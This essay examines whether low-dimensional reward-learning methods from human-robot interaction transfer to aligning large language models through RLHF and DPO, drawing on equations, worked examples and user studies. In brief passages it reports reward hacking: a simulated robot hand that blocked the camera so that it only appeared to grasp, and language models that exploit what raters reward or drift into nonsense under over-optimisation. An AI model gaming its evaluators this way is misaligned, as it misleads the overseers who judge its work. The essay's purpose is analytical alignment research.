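# Do low-dimensional reward-learning methods from human-robot interaction transfer to the alignment of large language models?

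## What is being claimed, and what would count as transfer?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses people's choices and actions to infer what they want, instead of pursuing a goal written by an engineer. Engineers use it because written goals tend to leave things out. A robot that clears tables needs a reward function, a rule that scores each behaviour by how much a person wants it. If the rule counts the plates that reach the sink but ignores those that break on the way, a robot that follows it well may break many plates.

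From about 2016, researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots work together, tackled this problem with very small models. They chose a few measurable properties of a robot's motion, such as its distance from a person, and had the robot estimate how much a particular person cared about each. The robot based its estimates on the person's actions, which could be picking the better of two motions, demonstrating one, or pushing the robot's arm aside during a task.

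Developers of large language models have a similar problem, since nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. They usually address it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly.

Some researchers think the lessons of the robot work also apply to language models, and therefore to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. The opposing view is that the robot results depended on small models, helpful people and physical tasks, and that none of these conditions holds for language models. Whether the two views conflict depends on what "apply" means, which is easier to define after setting out the mathematics.

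### A reward made of a few weights

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out a standard version of the robot method. They describe a robot's behaviour as a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory and w is the list of weights. For a car, the features might be its speed, its distance from the centre of the lane and its distance from the nearest other car. The engineer chooses the features beforehand, so the robot learns only the weights. This kind of method is called low-dimensional because it learns only a handful of numbers.

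To learn them, the robot shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. Write ψ for the difference between their features, φ(A) − φ(B). The gap in reward is then w·ψ, and a perfectly consistent person would choose A whenever that gap is positive. Real people waver, especially when the options are close. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which the chance of choosing A rises smoothly with the gap:

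P(A chosen | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

The chance is 0.5 with no gap, 0.73 with a gap of 1, and 0.98 with a gap of 4. Statisticians call this formula for pairs the Bradley-Terry model. Roboticists call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, whether there are two options or many.

The robot does not commit itself to a single w. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, p(w), and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

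p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w)

In words, weights that made the person's answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose some.

For example, a robot arm carries cups past a person, and each motion has two features, its clearance from the person and its speed. The robot starts with probability 0.5 that the person cares only about clearance, w = (1,0), and 0.5 that the person cares only about speed, w = (0,1). Motion A has two more units of clearance than motion B and one less unit of speed, so ψ = (2,−1). The person picks A.

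If the person cares about clearance, the reward gap is 2 and the probability of picking A is 0.88. If the person cares about speed, the gap is −1 and the probability is 0.27. After the person picks A, the probability that they care about clearance is 0.5 × 0.88 divided by (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or about 0.77. It would have fallen to 0.14 if they had picked B. If they pick A again in a second comparison with the same feature difference, it rises to about 0.91.

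Suppose the robot had instead shown a pair that differs by (1,1), so that one motion is both faster and further away. Both hypotheses would give the better motion a probability of 0.73, so the person's answer would leave the belief at 0.5. Active querying aims to avoid such uninformative questions by choosing the comparison whose answer should teach the robot the most. Now suppose that the person picked A because it was quieter, and that noise is not among the features. Belief in the clearance hypothesis would still rise to 0.77, and further answers of the same kind would push it towards certainty, but nothing in the calculation would show that both hypotheses are wrong. Researchers call this problem misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside what the method can represent.

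Practical versions replace the two candidates with a continuous range. Bıyık and Sadigh limit w to vectors of length one or less, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. They represent the belief by 1,000 sampled weight vectors. In simulation, they draw a "true" w at random, use it to answer the questions, and compute a score from the angle between it and the average of the robot's belief. The score is 1 when the two point the same way. This very clean test is possible because the experimenter has put a true w inside the space that the robot searches.

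Comparisons are only one kind of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that most human behaviour towards a robot can be modelled as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for a robot behaviour, and the probability of choosing it grows exponentially with the reward of that behaviour, multiplied by a coefficient β for how reliably the person chooses well. The options can be implicit. When someone hits the off switch, the alternative was to leave it alone. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do, so the press amounts to a comparison between those two. Similarly, the instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, and a robot that considers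 the unspoken alternatives can infer this.

If the signals are independent given the reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities and learn from all of them at once. Jeon and colleagues warn that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable. Many researchers therefore compute only the single reward function that best fits the data, and in more recent work that function is a neural network.

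### The same pieces in a language model

In the language-model version, a prompt x and an answer y take the place of the trajectory. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out the usual pipeline. Developers start from a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task. They sample pairs of answers from the result, and people mark the better of each pair. The assumption about how people choose is the one from robotics, with a general reward r where w·φ used to be:

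P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that outputs r, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The network often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top, which converts the activity of the last internal layer into a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes removing the layer that normally produces words and training the network to output a single number instead.

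If h(x,y) is the activity in that last layer, the reward is r(x,y) = w·h(x,y). This is the same formula as the robot's, but training adjusts h along with w, so nobody chose the features and nobody can be expected to say what each one measures. Standard fitting also returns a single reward function rather than a probability distribution over reward functions. In the cups example, it would select the clearance hypothesis after either one answer or a hundred, and the result wouldn't show whether the belief in that hypothesis was 0.77 or nearly certain.

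The last stage is reinforcement learning, training by trial and score. The language model, written π, changes so as to maximise

average of r(x,y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this stage and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has drifted from the old one. Rafailov and colleagues write the coefficient as β, the letter that roboticists use for a person's reliability; λ avoids the confusion. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only answers like those of the starting model and may be badly wrong elsewhere. A language model that trains too hard against it can raise its score while its answers get worse, which is over-optimisation. The InstructGPT researchers applied the penalty at every token, the word-fragments in which a language model writes, to limit exactly this. A robot that keeps a belief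 over w has another way to be careful, since it can avoid behaviour on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. The drift penalty is blunter. It charges for every departure from the starting model, whether or not there is any doubt about the reward in that direction.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

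π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model takes the old one and tilts it towards high-reward answers. With λ = 1, an answer worth one unit more than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7; with λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

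Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. But the noisy-choice model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The resulting formula for people's choices contains only the language model and its starting point. Developers can fit this formula directly to the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF, which has separate stages.

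DPO's derivation suggests that it is still a form of reward learning, and so still connected to the work in robotics. DPO is a change of variables, and Rafailov and colleagues describe it as equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is written in terms of the language model. If people do not choose as the noisy-choice model assumes, DPO has the same error as a reward model. It also produces a single best fit instead of a probability distribution over possible rewards.

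The comparison applies to only part of language-model training, because preference learning is no longer the only method used after pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model trains on problems where a program can check the result. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't involve inferring preferences from people's choices, so robot reward learning has little to offer it directly. Lambert describes the preference stage as the one that relies on a learned proxy for the true objective and on noisier data, so lessons from robots are most likely to matter there.

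### The case for relevance

Reduced to premises, the case runs as follows.

1. Robots and language models face the same inference problem. A person has preferences that nobody can write down in full, and the machine has to recover them from what the person does.
2. The methods use the same mathematics, namely a reward function, a model of noisy choice, and a fit to observed choices.
3. When this kind of inference fails, the failure shows up in small systems, where an experimenter knows the true reward and can see what went wrong.

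If all three hold, experiments with a few weights are evidence about systems with billions of parameters, and much cheaper evidence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did much of the groundwork. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find the reward that explains a set of demonstrations. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game, a formal model in which a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows. Both papers state the general problem and support the first premise, but they do not by themselves show that results from a particular robot carry over to a particular chatbot.

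Jeon and colleagues go further, presenting their framework in the closing discussion as a contribution to aligning AI agents in general. Their examples range from assistive robots and autonomous cars to recommender systems. They hope for agents that stay uncertain about their reward and refine it over time from many kinds of feedback. The examples don't include language models, so in 2020 readers still had to infer that the framework extended to them. Jeon and colleagues also caution that if the robot's model of the person is wrong, learning from the person may leave the robot with a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

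Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make the most direct statement about language models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They write that RLHF "faces many old problems" and that its components have a history of difficulties in human-computer interaction and AI safety. They do not name human-robot interaction as a field, but they cite its work throughout. When they argue that a reward function cannot easily represent one person's values, they cite robot studies in which the reward model was too narrow to capture what the person wanted. They also draw on robotics, or on theory developed alongside it, when they discuss corrections, choosing which comparison to ask for, and keeping the reward uncertain. They recommend assistance games as a framework for analysing RLHF. Erdem Bıyık, Dragan, Dorsa Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell, who did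 much of the robot work, were advising authors on the paper.

An example from Casper and colleagues illustrates the third premise. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it, because the two looked alike on the screen. The setting is simple enough that anyone can see that the people rewarded the appearance of success. Casper and colleagues discuss this alongside the concern that language models exploit the gap between what is good and what evaluators rate as good.

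Some of the premises are better supported than others. The equations show the shared mathematics, at least up to the point where the robot method keeps its belief about the reward and the language-model method discards it. The inference problem is the same as formally defined, though the definition leaves out who the people are and how much they can see. The argument depends mostly on the claim that small systems reveal the failures that matter in large ones. This is an empirical claim, and neither Casper and colleagues' citations nor the neatness of Jeon and colleagues' formalism can establish it.

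### The objection, condition by condition

The objection holds that the robot results came from favourable conditions, and that three of these are missing when people train language models.

The best-known advantage is the small feature space. When the reward has only a few weights, w, on hand-chosen features, a computer can track the full probability distribution over w, and the experimenter can interpret the result. Both are harder when a network learns its own features. A less obvious benefit is that an engineer who picks the right features has already specified much of what matters, so quick learning in a study may be due to that choice.

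The people also differ between the two settings. The noisy-choice model describes someone whose choices approximately maximise the reward the robot is trying to learn. This suits a volunteer who understands the task and wants the robot to do well. It is less obviously right for a large pool of paid raters who work quickly and disagree with one another, or for a user trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

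The remaining condition is that the tasks were physical. A person can watch a robot arm carry a cup from beginning to end, and sensors can measure clearance and speed. The merits of a legal argument or a long computer program are harder to judge at a glance, and no existing sensor measures them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised modern RLHF, already questioned whether earlier methods would scale and work with real people. Christiano and colleagues compared their approach with two earlier lines of research. Akrour and colleagues had learned from preferences in small problems, including continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues had used Bayesian inference with hand-coded features, and had tested it on synthetic answers drawn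 from their own model of the person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether those Bayesian methods could extend to complex tasks or work with real human feedback.

Their own experiments did both. Using comparisons from human raters, most of them contractors, they trained simulated robots on 700 comparisons per task and Atari players on 5,500 per game. Acting as raters themselves, they also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. However, they succeeded by replacing the linear reward and hand-coded features with a neural network, which supports the objection. On the physical condition, the same experiments are evidence against it, since a method now used for text was first demonstrated at scale on simulated bodies and video games.

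The conditions can be separated, and treating them as one makes the objection look stronger than it may be. A condition matters to a result only if relaxing it changes the result. Researchers can let a robot learn its own features while keeping a cooperative user and a physical task. They can also put a small set of named features on top of a language model, or have a simulated person with a known reward answer questions about text. If a finding holds without a small feature space but fails with careless raters, the raters are the problem, and better reward models will not fix it.

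### Four things that can transfer

At least four kinds of thing can transfer between the fields, and they need different tests. Much of the disagreement comes from treating "the robot results" as all one kind.

An algorithm transfers if developers can run it on language-model data and it beats a plain alternative with the same resources. This is the most demanding test, and the objection is strongest here. Bıyık and Sadigh, for example, prove a guarantee about how fast two of their query-selection procedures narrow the belief about the weights w. The proof assumes that people answer exactly as the noisy-choice model predicts, and it ignores errors from sampling w and possible trajectories. These simplifications are tolerable with a handful of weights, but with a neural network there may be no usable belief about w, and the procedure would need a substitute for the quantity it optimises.

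A concept, such as the assistance game or the idea that a machine should remain unsure of its goal, can transfer without any shared code. The transfer matters when it changes what developers build or measure. A looser test would be too easy to pass, because almost any system fits a sufficiently general description. For example, Christiano and colleagues correctly remark that their method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person may only state preferences, but as far as the paper shows, the algorithm would have been the same without that concept.

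It can be hard to judge whether an empirical finding has transferred. Jeon and colleagues ran experiments in which a simulated learner chose its own type of feedback. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Language models are trained in the same order, first by imitating good examples and then from comparisons. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't establish transfer, because language-model developers have their own reasons for the order. Lambert notes that instruction tuning teaches a model the format of question and answer, and that RLHF needs a strong starting point to be effective. The finding would count as transferred if someone varied the order or mix of feedback with language models and found the same pattern for the same reason.

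Warnings about failure need the least evidence to transfer. If inference goes wrong with three features, a patient user and a visible task, there is no reason to expect it to improve when there are more features, more raters and output whose quality is hard to see. We can infer little about hard conditions from success under easy ones, but somewhat more from failure. This is the best argument for taking small experiments seriously, and it explains why someone can doubt that robot algorithms scale and still learn from their failures.

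The asymmetry has an exception, though, because some failures occur only when the model is too small. A richer set of features would fix the robot that could not represent a preference for quiet, and a neural network may well supply those features. Casper and colleagues point out that richer models have a different problem: many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with correct labels and unlimited data, and the one that training finds may generalise badly. So a warning transfers only if the mechanism behind it is still present in the larger system. Over-optimisation looks like a good candidate because its mechanism, optimising hard for an imperfect proxy for what people want, does not depend on the size of the model. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to produce nonsense when no penalty keeps them close to their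 starting point.

### Why a common ancestor proves little

Similarity between robot reward learning and RLHF is the easiest evidence of transfer to find, but it is weak. Both use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, and Jeon and colleagues note that choice models of this type are widespread in psychology, economics and AI. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, some years before the robot work at issue. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) goes back much further and describes RLHF as a combination of once-distant fields, each with its own assumptions about human nature, starting with the assumption that human preferences exist at all.

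The citations in Christiano and colleagues' paper fit this picture. Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues and take their way of eliciting preferences closely from Wilson and colleagues. They cite the assistance game, but not the paper on active preference-based learning that Sadigh, Dragan and two co-authors published in the same year, which became a starting point for much of the later robot work, including Bıyık and Sadigh's. The two papers from that year seem to have developed in parallel from shared earlier work, so the features they have in common probably come from that work. That RLHF works with a Bradley-Terry likelihood is therefore no evidence that anything learned on robots after 2016 helped it to work.

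Evidence of transfer is a case in which researchers establish a result with robots, and others then use or test it on language models and learn something that was not already part of the two fields' shared background. A citation in a survey suggests where to look for such a case but is not enough to establish one.

Common ancestry does justify expecting methods that share an assumption to be exposed to the same error if that assumption is false. If people's choices depart from the noisy-choice model in some regular way, a robot with three weights and a reward model with billions of parameters will both infer the wrong preferences. It may be cheaper to find out how people's choices differ from the model's predictions in a laboratory with a robot arm and a few dozen volunteers.

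## What did the robot experiments show, and under what conditions?

Each of the experiments behind the best-known robot results had between ten and fifteen participants, who taught a robot arm or a simulated car by comparing two motions, demonstrating the task, or pushing the arm while it moved. The experimenters fixed the reward features in advance, and often also the preferences participants were supposed to teach.

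### Driving and the volume removal rule

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) tried to learn how a person wants a car to drive by asking them to compare pairs of trajectories. They used comparisons because some manoeuvres are hard to demonstrate and people struggle to put a number on a motion. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), contrasts rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with saying which of two manoeuvres is safer. For each comparison, the program generated both trajectories by searching over the starting positions, the other cars' movements and two sets of controls for the person's car, within the car's physical limits.

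To choose a question, the program treated its belief p(w) as having a total volume of 1 and looked for the question whose answer would remove the most. Write a for the average of P(A chosen | w) over the belief. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by P(A chosen | w), and before rescaling the total falls from 1 to a. That answer removes 1 − a. If the person picks B, the total falls to 1 − a and the answer removes a. The robot doesn't know which answer will come, so the rule counts the smaller removal and selects the pair of trajectories that makes it largest:

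choose A and B to maximise min(1 − a, a)

The score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the robot considers the two answers equally likely.

In the cups example, with belief split evenly between clearance and speed, a is 0.57 for the pair with ψ = (2,−1), so that question removes a volume of at least 0.43. For the uninformative pair that differs by (1,1), a is 0.73, so the question still removes at least 0.27. Its answer shrinks both hypotheses in the same proportion, and this counts as removed volume even though rescaling restores the original belief. The rule still ranks the useful question higher, but the minimum volume for the useless one is more than half as large.

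Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of questions needed. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, a robot that always picks the best next question removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible sequence would remove, provided it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. To reach 95 per cent, it needs about three times as many. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, later pointed out that the bound is a poor guide to how much the robot learns, because the theorem measures volume before rescaling.

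In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' program converged on the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose questions actively or did not generate their own trajectories. When they then tested it with real people, the rewards learned from different participants were very similar. This may mean that people want similar things from a car, or that the features were too coarse to distinguish between drivers. Later studies with a similar simulator used four features: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading, and distance to other vehicles.

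### Starting from a demonstration

A choice between two motions carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that starts with no idea what the person wants needs many of them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had the person demonstrate the task first. Their method, DemPref, treats the demonstration as a noisy choice among all possible trajectories:

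P(demonstration ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(ξ))

Here β is again the person's reliability, so a small value makes the demonstration weak evidence. The demonstration gives the robot a starting belief, which the comparisons then refine. Palan and colleagues did not rely on demonstrations alone because people find it hard to operate an arm with many joints and may not want the behaviour they demonstrate. In an earlier experiment, drivers did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they did.

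In simulation, a robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons estimated the true weights as accurately as Sadigh and colleagues' method did with 30 comparisons in the driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 on a simulated arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the robot learned more slowly from three than from one because poor demonstrations concentrated its belief on the wrong weights.

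Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm, to reach a target. Each person used two methods. In one, they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the robot learned from them by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the other, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison questions. Palan and colleagues trained a controller in simulation on each learned reward, then ran the robot in a layout different from the one used in training. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with the combined method, and they preferred to use that method again (p = 0.02 for each). They did not rate it as easier (p = 0.30). Several complained that the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, a delay that Bıyık and Sadigh's batches were meant to reduce.

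Palan and colleagues had chosen the amounts of feedback so that a simulated person would teach about equally well either way. The gap with real people therefore suggests that their demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones, and many participants did struggle to control the arm. The change of layout also mattered, because some robots trained only on demonstrations had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle and made no attempt to reach the target when the obstacle was closer. Bıyık and colleagues report the same 15-person study in their 2020 paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence on this point.

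One participant found the comparison questions tricky to understand. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this kind of complaint to volume removal, the method the Fetch study used to choose its questions.

### Why volume removal asks questions that people cannot answer

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is always among the best under volume removal, though the robot can learn nothing from the answer. If the robot shows the same motion twice, for example, the person can only guess, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights are, and the question gets the highest possible score. Very similar options have the same problem. In their example, a car needs to learn how fast to merge, and at first any speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is treated as equally likely. Splitting the range in half leads to a choice between 24.9 and 25.1, which a passenger could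 not tell apart.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed information gain as a replacement, and Bıyık and colleagues' paper develops it. The rule chooses the question that maximises

H(answer) − average over p(w) of H(answer | w)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second estimates how unsure the person will be when answering. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Showing the same motion twice scores 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible value.

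For the cups, with belief still divided evenly between the two hypotheses, the rules give these scores:

| Feature difference (clearance, speed) | Chance of A if clearance matters | Chance of A if speed matters | Volume removed, at least | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| (2, −1) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
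| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the identical pair as high as the most informative question in the table and higher than (2,−1), even though the robot would have learned something from (2,−1).

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people on simulators for driving and for tossing an object into a basket, and with 12 people on the Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, those questions also included significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart. After those two tasks, participants watched the best motion under each learned reward and preferred the one learned through information gain (p < 0.05). In simulation, information gain learned faster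 on every task. Letting people answer "about equal" helped volume removal, because identical pairs then no longer get the top score, but information gain still performed better.

In these studies, the experimenters asked participants to rank the features, described in plain language, before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers. This favored the noisy-choice model, because people who have just ranked lane position above speed are more likely to answer as if they had fixed weights on those features.

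Information gain lacks even the limited guarantee that volume removal has. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) objects that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour, so a robot using information gain may ask about distinctions that never affect what it does. The paper instead proposes reducing error in the resulting behaviour, and in simulation this method learned more efficiently and asked easier questions than earlier methods. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge later research in which information-gain questions, though easy to answer, could mislead people into thinking the robot had not learned something when it had.

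The information-gain rule also determines when the robot stops asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain for demands such as the person's time, and end the session when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. The calculation needs a probability distribution over rewards, not a single best estimate.

### A push on the arm as evidence

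Robots usually treat a person's push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Someone who wants a mug carried lower has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that people often push because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the reward.

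Their method turns a push into a comparison between two trajectories. The robot has a planned path, ξ_R. It takes the force of the push and bends the path smoothly in that direction, which gives ξ_H, its guess at the path the person intended. The person's choice model resembles the earlier ones, with a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Here λ sets how much effort counts, and has nothing to do with the λ in the RLHF objective. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is too hard to compute exactly, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it. They also assume a bell-shaped prior, with variance α, around the initial weights w₀. The most probable weights after several pushes are then those that maximise

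sum over pushes of w·[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2α

The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on w. Setting the derivative to zero gives an update that the robot can apply after each push:

w_new = w_old + α[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)]

If the person's path has more of a feature than the robot's, the weight on that feature rises. The robot then replans the rest of the motion.

Suppose the arm carrying cups starts with w = (0.2, 0.8) for clearance and speed, and α is 0.1. A push moves the path further from the person, which adds two units of clearance, and the longer route reduces speed by one unit. The new weights are (0.4, 0.7). The robot has learned that clearance matters more, as the person intended, but also that speed matters less, which the person may not have meant.

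To react in real time, the robot keeps only the most probable reward weights rather than a probability distribution over them, and it doesn't plan its movements to gather information. This makes the method closer to standard RLHF than the driving work is. Some of the robot results therefore did not depend on tracking uncertainty about the reward.

Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a JACO2 arm that carried a cup. They had to keep the cup upright in one task, close to the table in another, and away from a laptop in a third. The reward in each task had two features, velocity and the one that needed correcting. Participants tried every task twice with learning and twice with impedance control. With learning, they used significantly less force and spent significantly less time in contact with the robot, and its motion came closer to the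 desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, participants scored the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for impedance control, but they did not find it more predictable.

The p-values for force, time and motion probably overstate the certainty. The analysis used 116 degrees of freedom for error, as if all 120 attempts were independent, but only ten people made them, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The survey analysis treated each person as a single unit and still found large differences. The baseline is a bigger limitation, because impedance control doesn't learn. The study shows that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show whether this update is better than some other way of learning.

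*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extends the work and fills part of that gap. In simulation, the update outperformed impedance control and a method that only bent the current path in the direction of the push. It performed almost as well as a much slower, more complete solution computed offline. The paper also addresses unintended learning, the problem in the cups example. People can't easily move a many-jointed arm along one dimension of a task without changing others, so their pushes include unintended changes. The paper proposes updating only the feature most correlated with the correction. In the example, the weights would become (0.4, 0.8), with speed left unchanged. A second user study compared this restriction with learning from every feature.

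A single push may also be misleading on its own, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot consider several corrections together.

### Which results depend on the set-up?

| Study | Features | Teacher | Task | Questions or corrections | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | 4 in later studies | Simulated people, then volunteers | Simulated driving | About 30 in a later simulation of the method | Faster than methods without active or composed questions |
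| Palan and colleagues | 3 | 15 people | Fetch arm reaching past an obstacle | 1 demonstration and 15 questions, against 5 demonstrations | People preferred the combined method but did not find it easier |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 4 for driving, 4 for tossing, 3 for Fetch | 15 people on simulators, 12 on Fetch | Driving, tossing, reaching | 15 questions from each rule | Information gain gave easier questions and, in driving and tossing, preferred behaviour |
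| Bajcsy and colleagues | 2 per task | 10 people with technical backgrounds | JACO2 arm carrying a cup | Pushes at will, over 2 attempts per task with each method | Less force, less contact time, closer to the desired motion |
| Losey and colleagues | Fixed list, with one updated per push in the restricted version | Simulated people, then volunteers | JACO2 arm working near a person | Pushes during the task | In simulation, close to the full offline solution |

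The robots could learn from so few questions because their features were specified in advance. Fifteen comparisons supply at most fifteen bits, which can narrow down three weights but not also determine what a robot should measure. On the Fetch robot, the experimenters told participants to get the arm close to the target, avoid the obstacle and stay low. The three features were distance to the target, distance to the obstacle and height above the table, so the model already included everything the participants were supposed to care about. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the relevant features were known, and they say that real rewards would have more of them. Methods that learn their features lose the advantage of having them specified in advance.

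The studies also assumed that the teacher was trying to help. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objective themselves, because they could not observe what each participant wanted, and showed people the desired motion before they began. These participants could be clumsy, but they had no reason to mislead the robot and did not disagree with one another about the goal. The results therefore provide some evidence about honest mistakes, but very little about careless or hostile teachers.

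The proof that volume removal is flawed requires only that the answer probabilities sum to one and that people choose at random between identical options, so it also holds when a neural network computes the reward. Any method that picks comparisons by how unpredictable the answer looks, regardless of the reason, risks showing people pairs they can't tell apart. The information-gain formula doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum either, but it does need a usable distribution over rewards and a realistic model of when people find a choice hard.

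Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot using information gain learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. In simulation the benefit was consistent but small. The proof holds for any number of features, because a demonstration can improve the choice of questions only if it comes first, but it requires the robot to choose its questions actively. With a fixed set of comparisons, Bayes' rule gives the same belief in either order, so the theorem can't explain why language-model developers usually start with imitation.

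Unintended learning seems likely to occur in larger feature spaces too, because a correction to almost anything changes more than the person intended. For example, someone fixing an error in a paragraph may also make it shorter. The remedy of updating one feature at a time is harder to transfer, because it requires a list of features to choose from, which a standard reward model doesn't have.

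## What happens when the reward features are not given in advance?

A language model's reward model has to learn from data which properties of an answer matter. A simple counting argument suggests that this should take far more data than fitting weights to an engineer's list of features. This is the clearest argument for the objection about small feature spaces.

### Counting bits

Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give this as the reason why learning from comparisons needs so much data. Suppose a robot has to know each weight to one part in ten. Singling out one of ten equally likely values takes log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3, so for d weights

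bits needed ≈ 3.3 · d

Specifying the weights on four driving features takes about 13 bits, which is consistent with the 15 questions that people answered under each rule in the driving study. The last layer of a mid-sized language model often has 4,096 units, and specifying a weight for each takes about 13,600 bits. Active querying brings each answer closer to the maximum of one bit, but most answers still fall short. At 0.30 bits per answer, the yield of one of the better questions in the cups example, learning four weights takes about 44 answers and learning 4,096 takes about 45,000.

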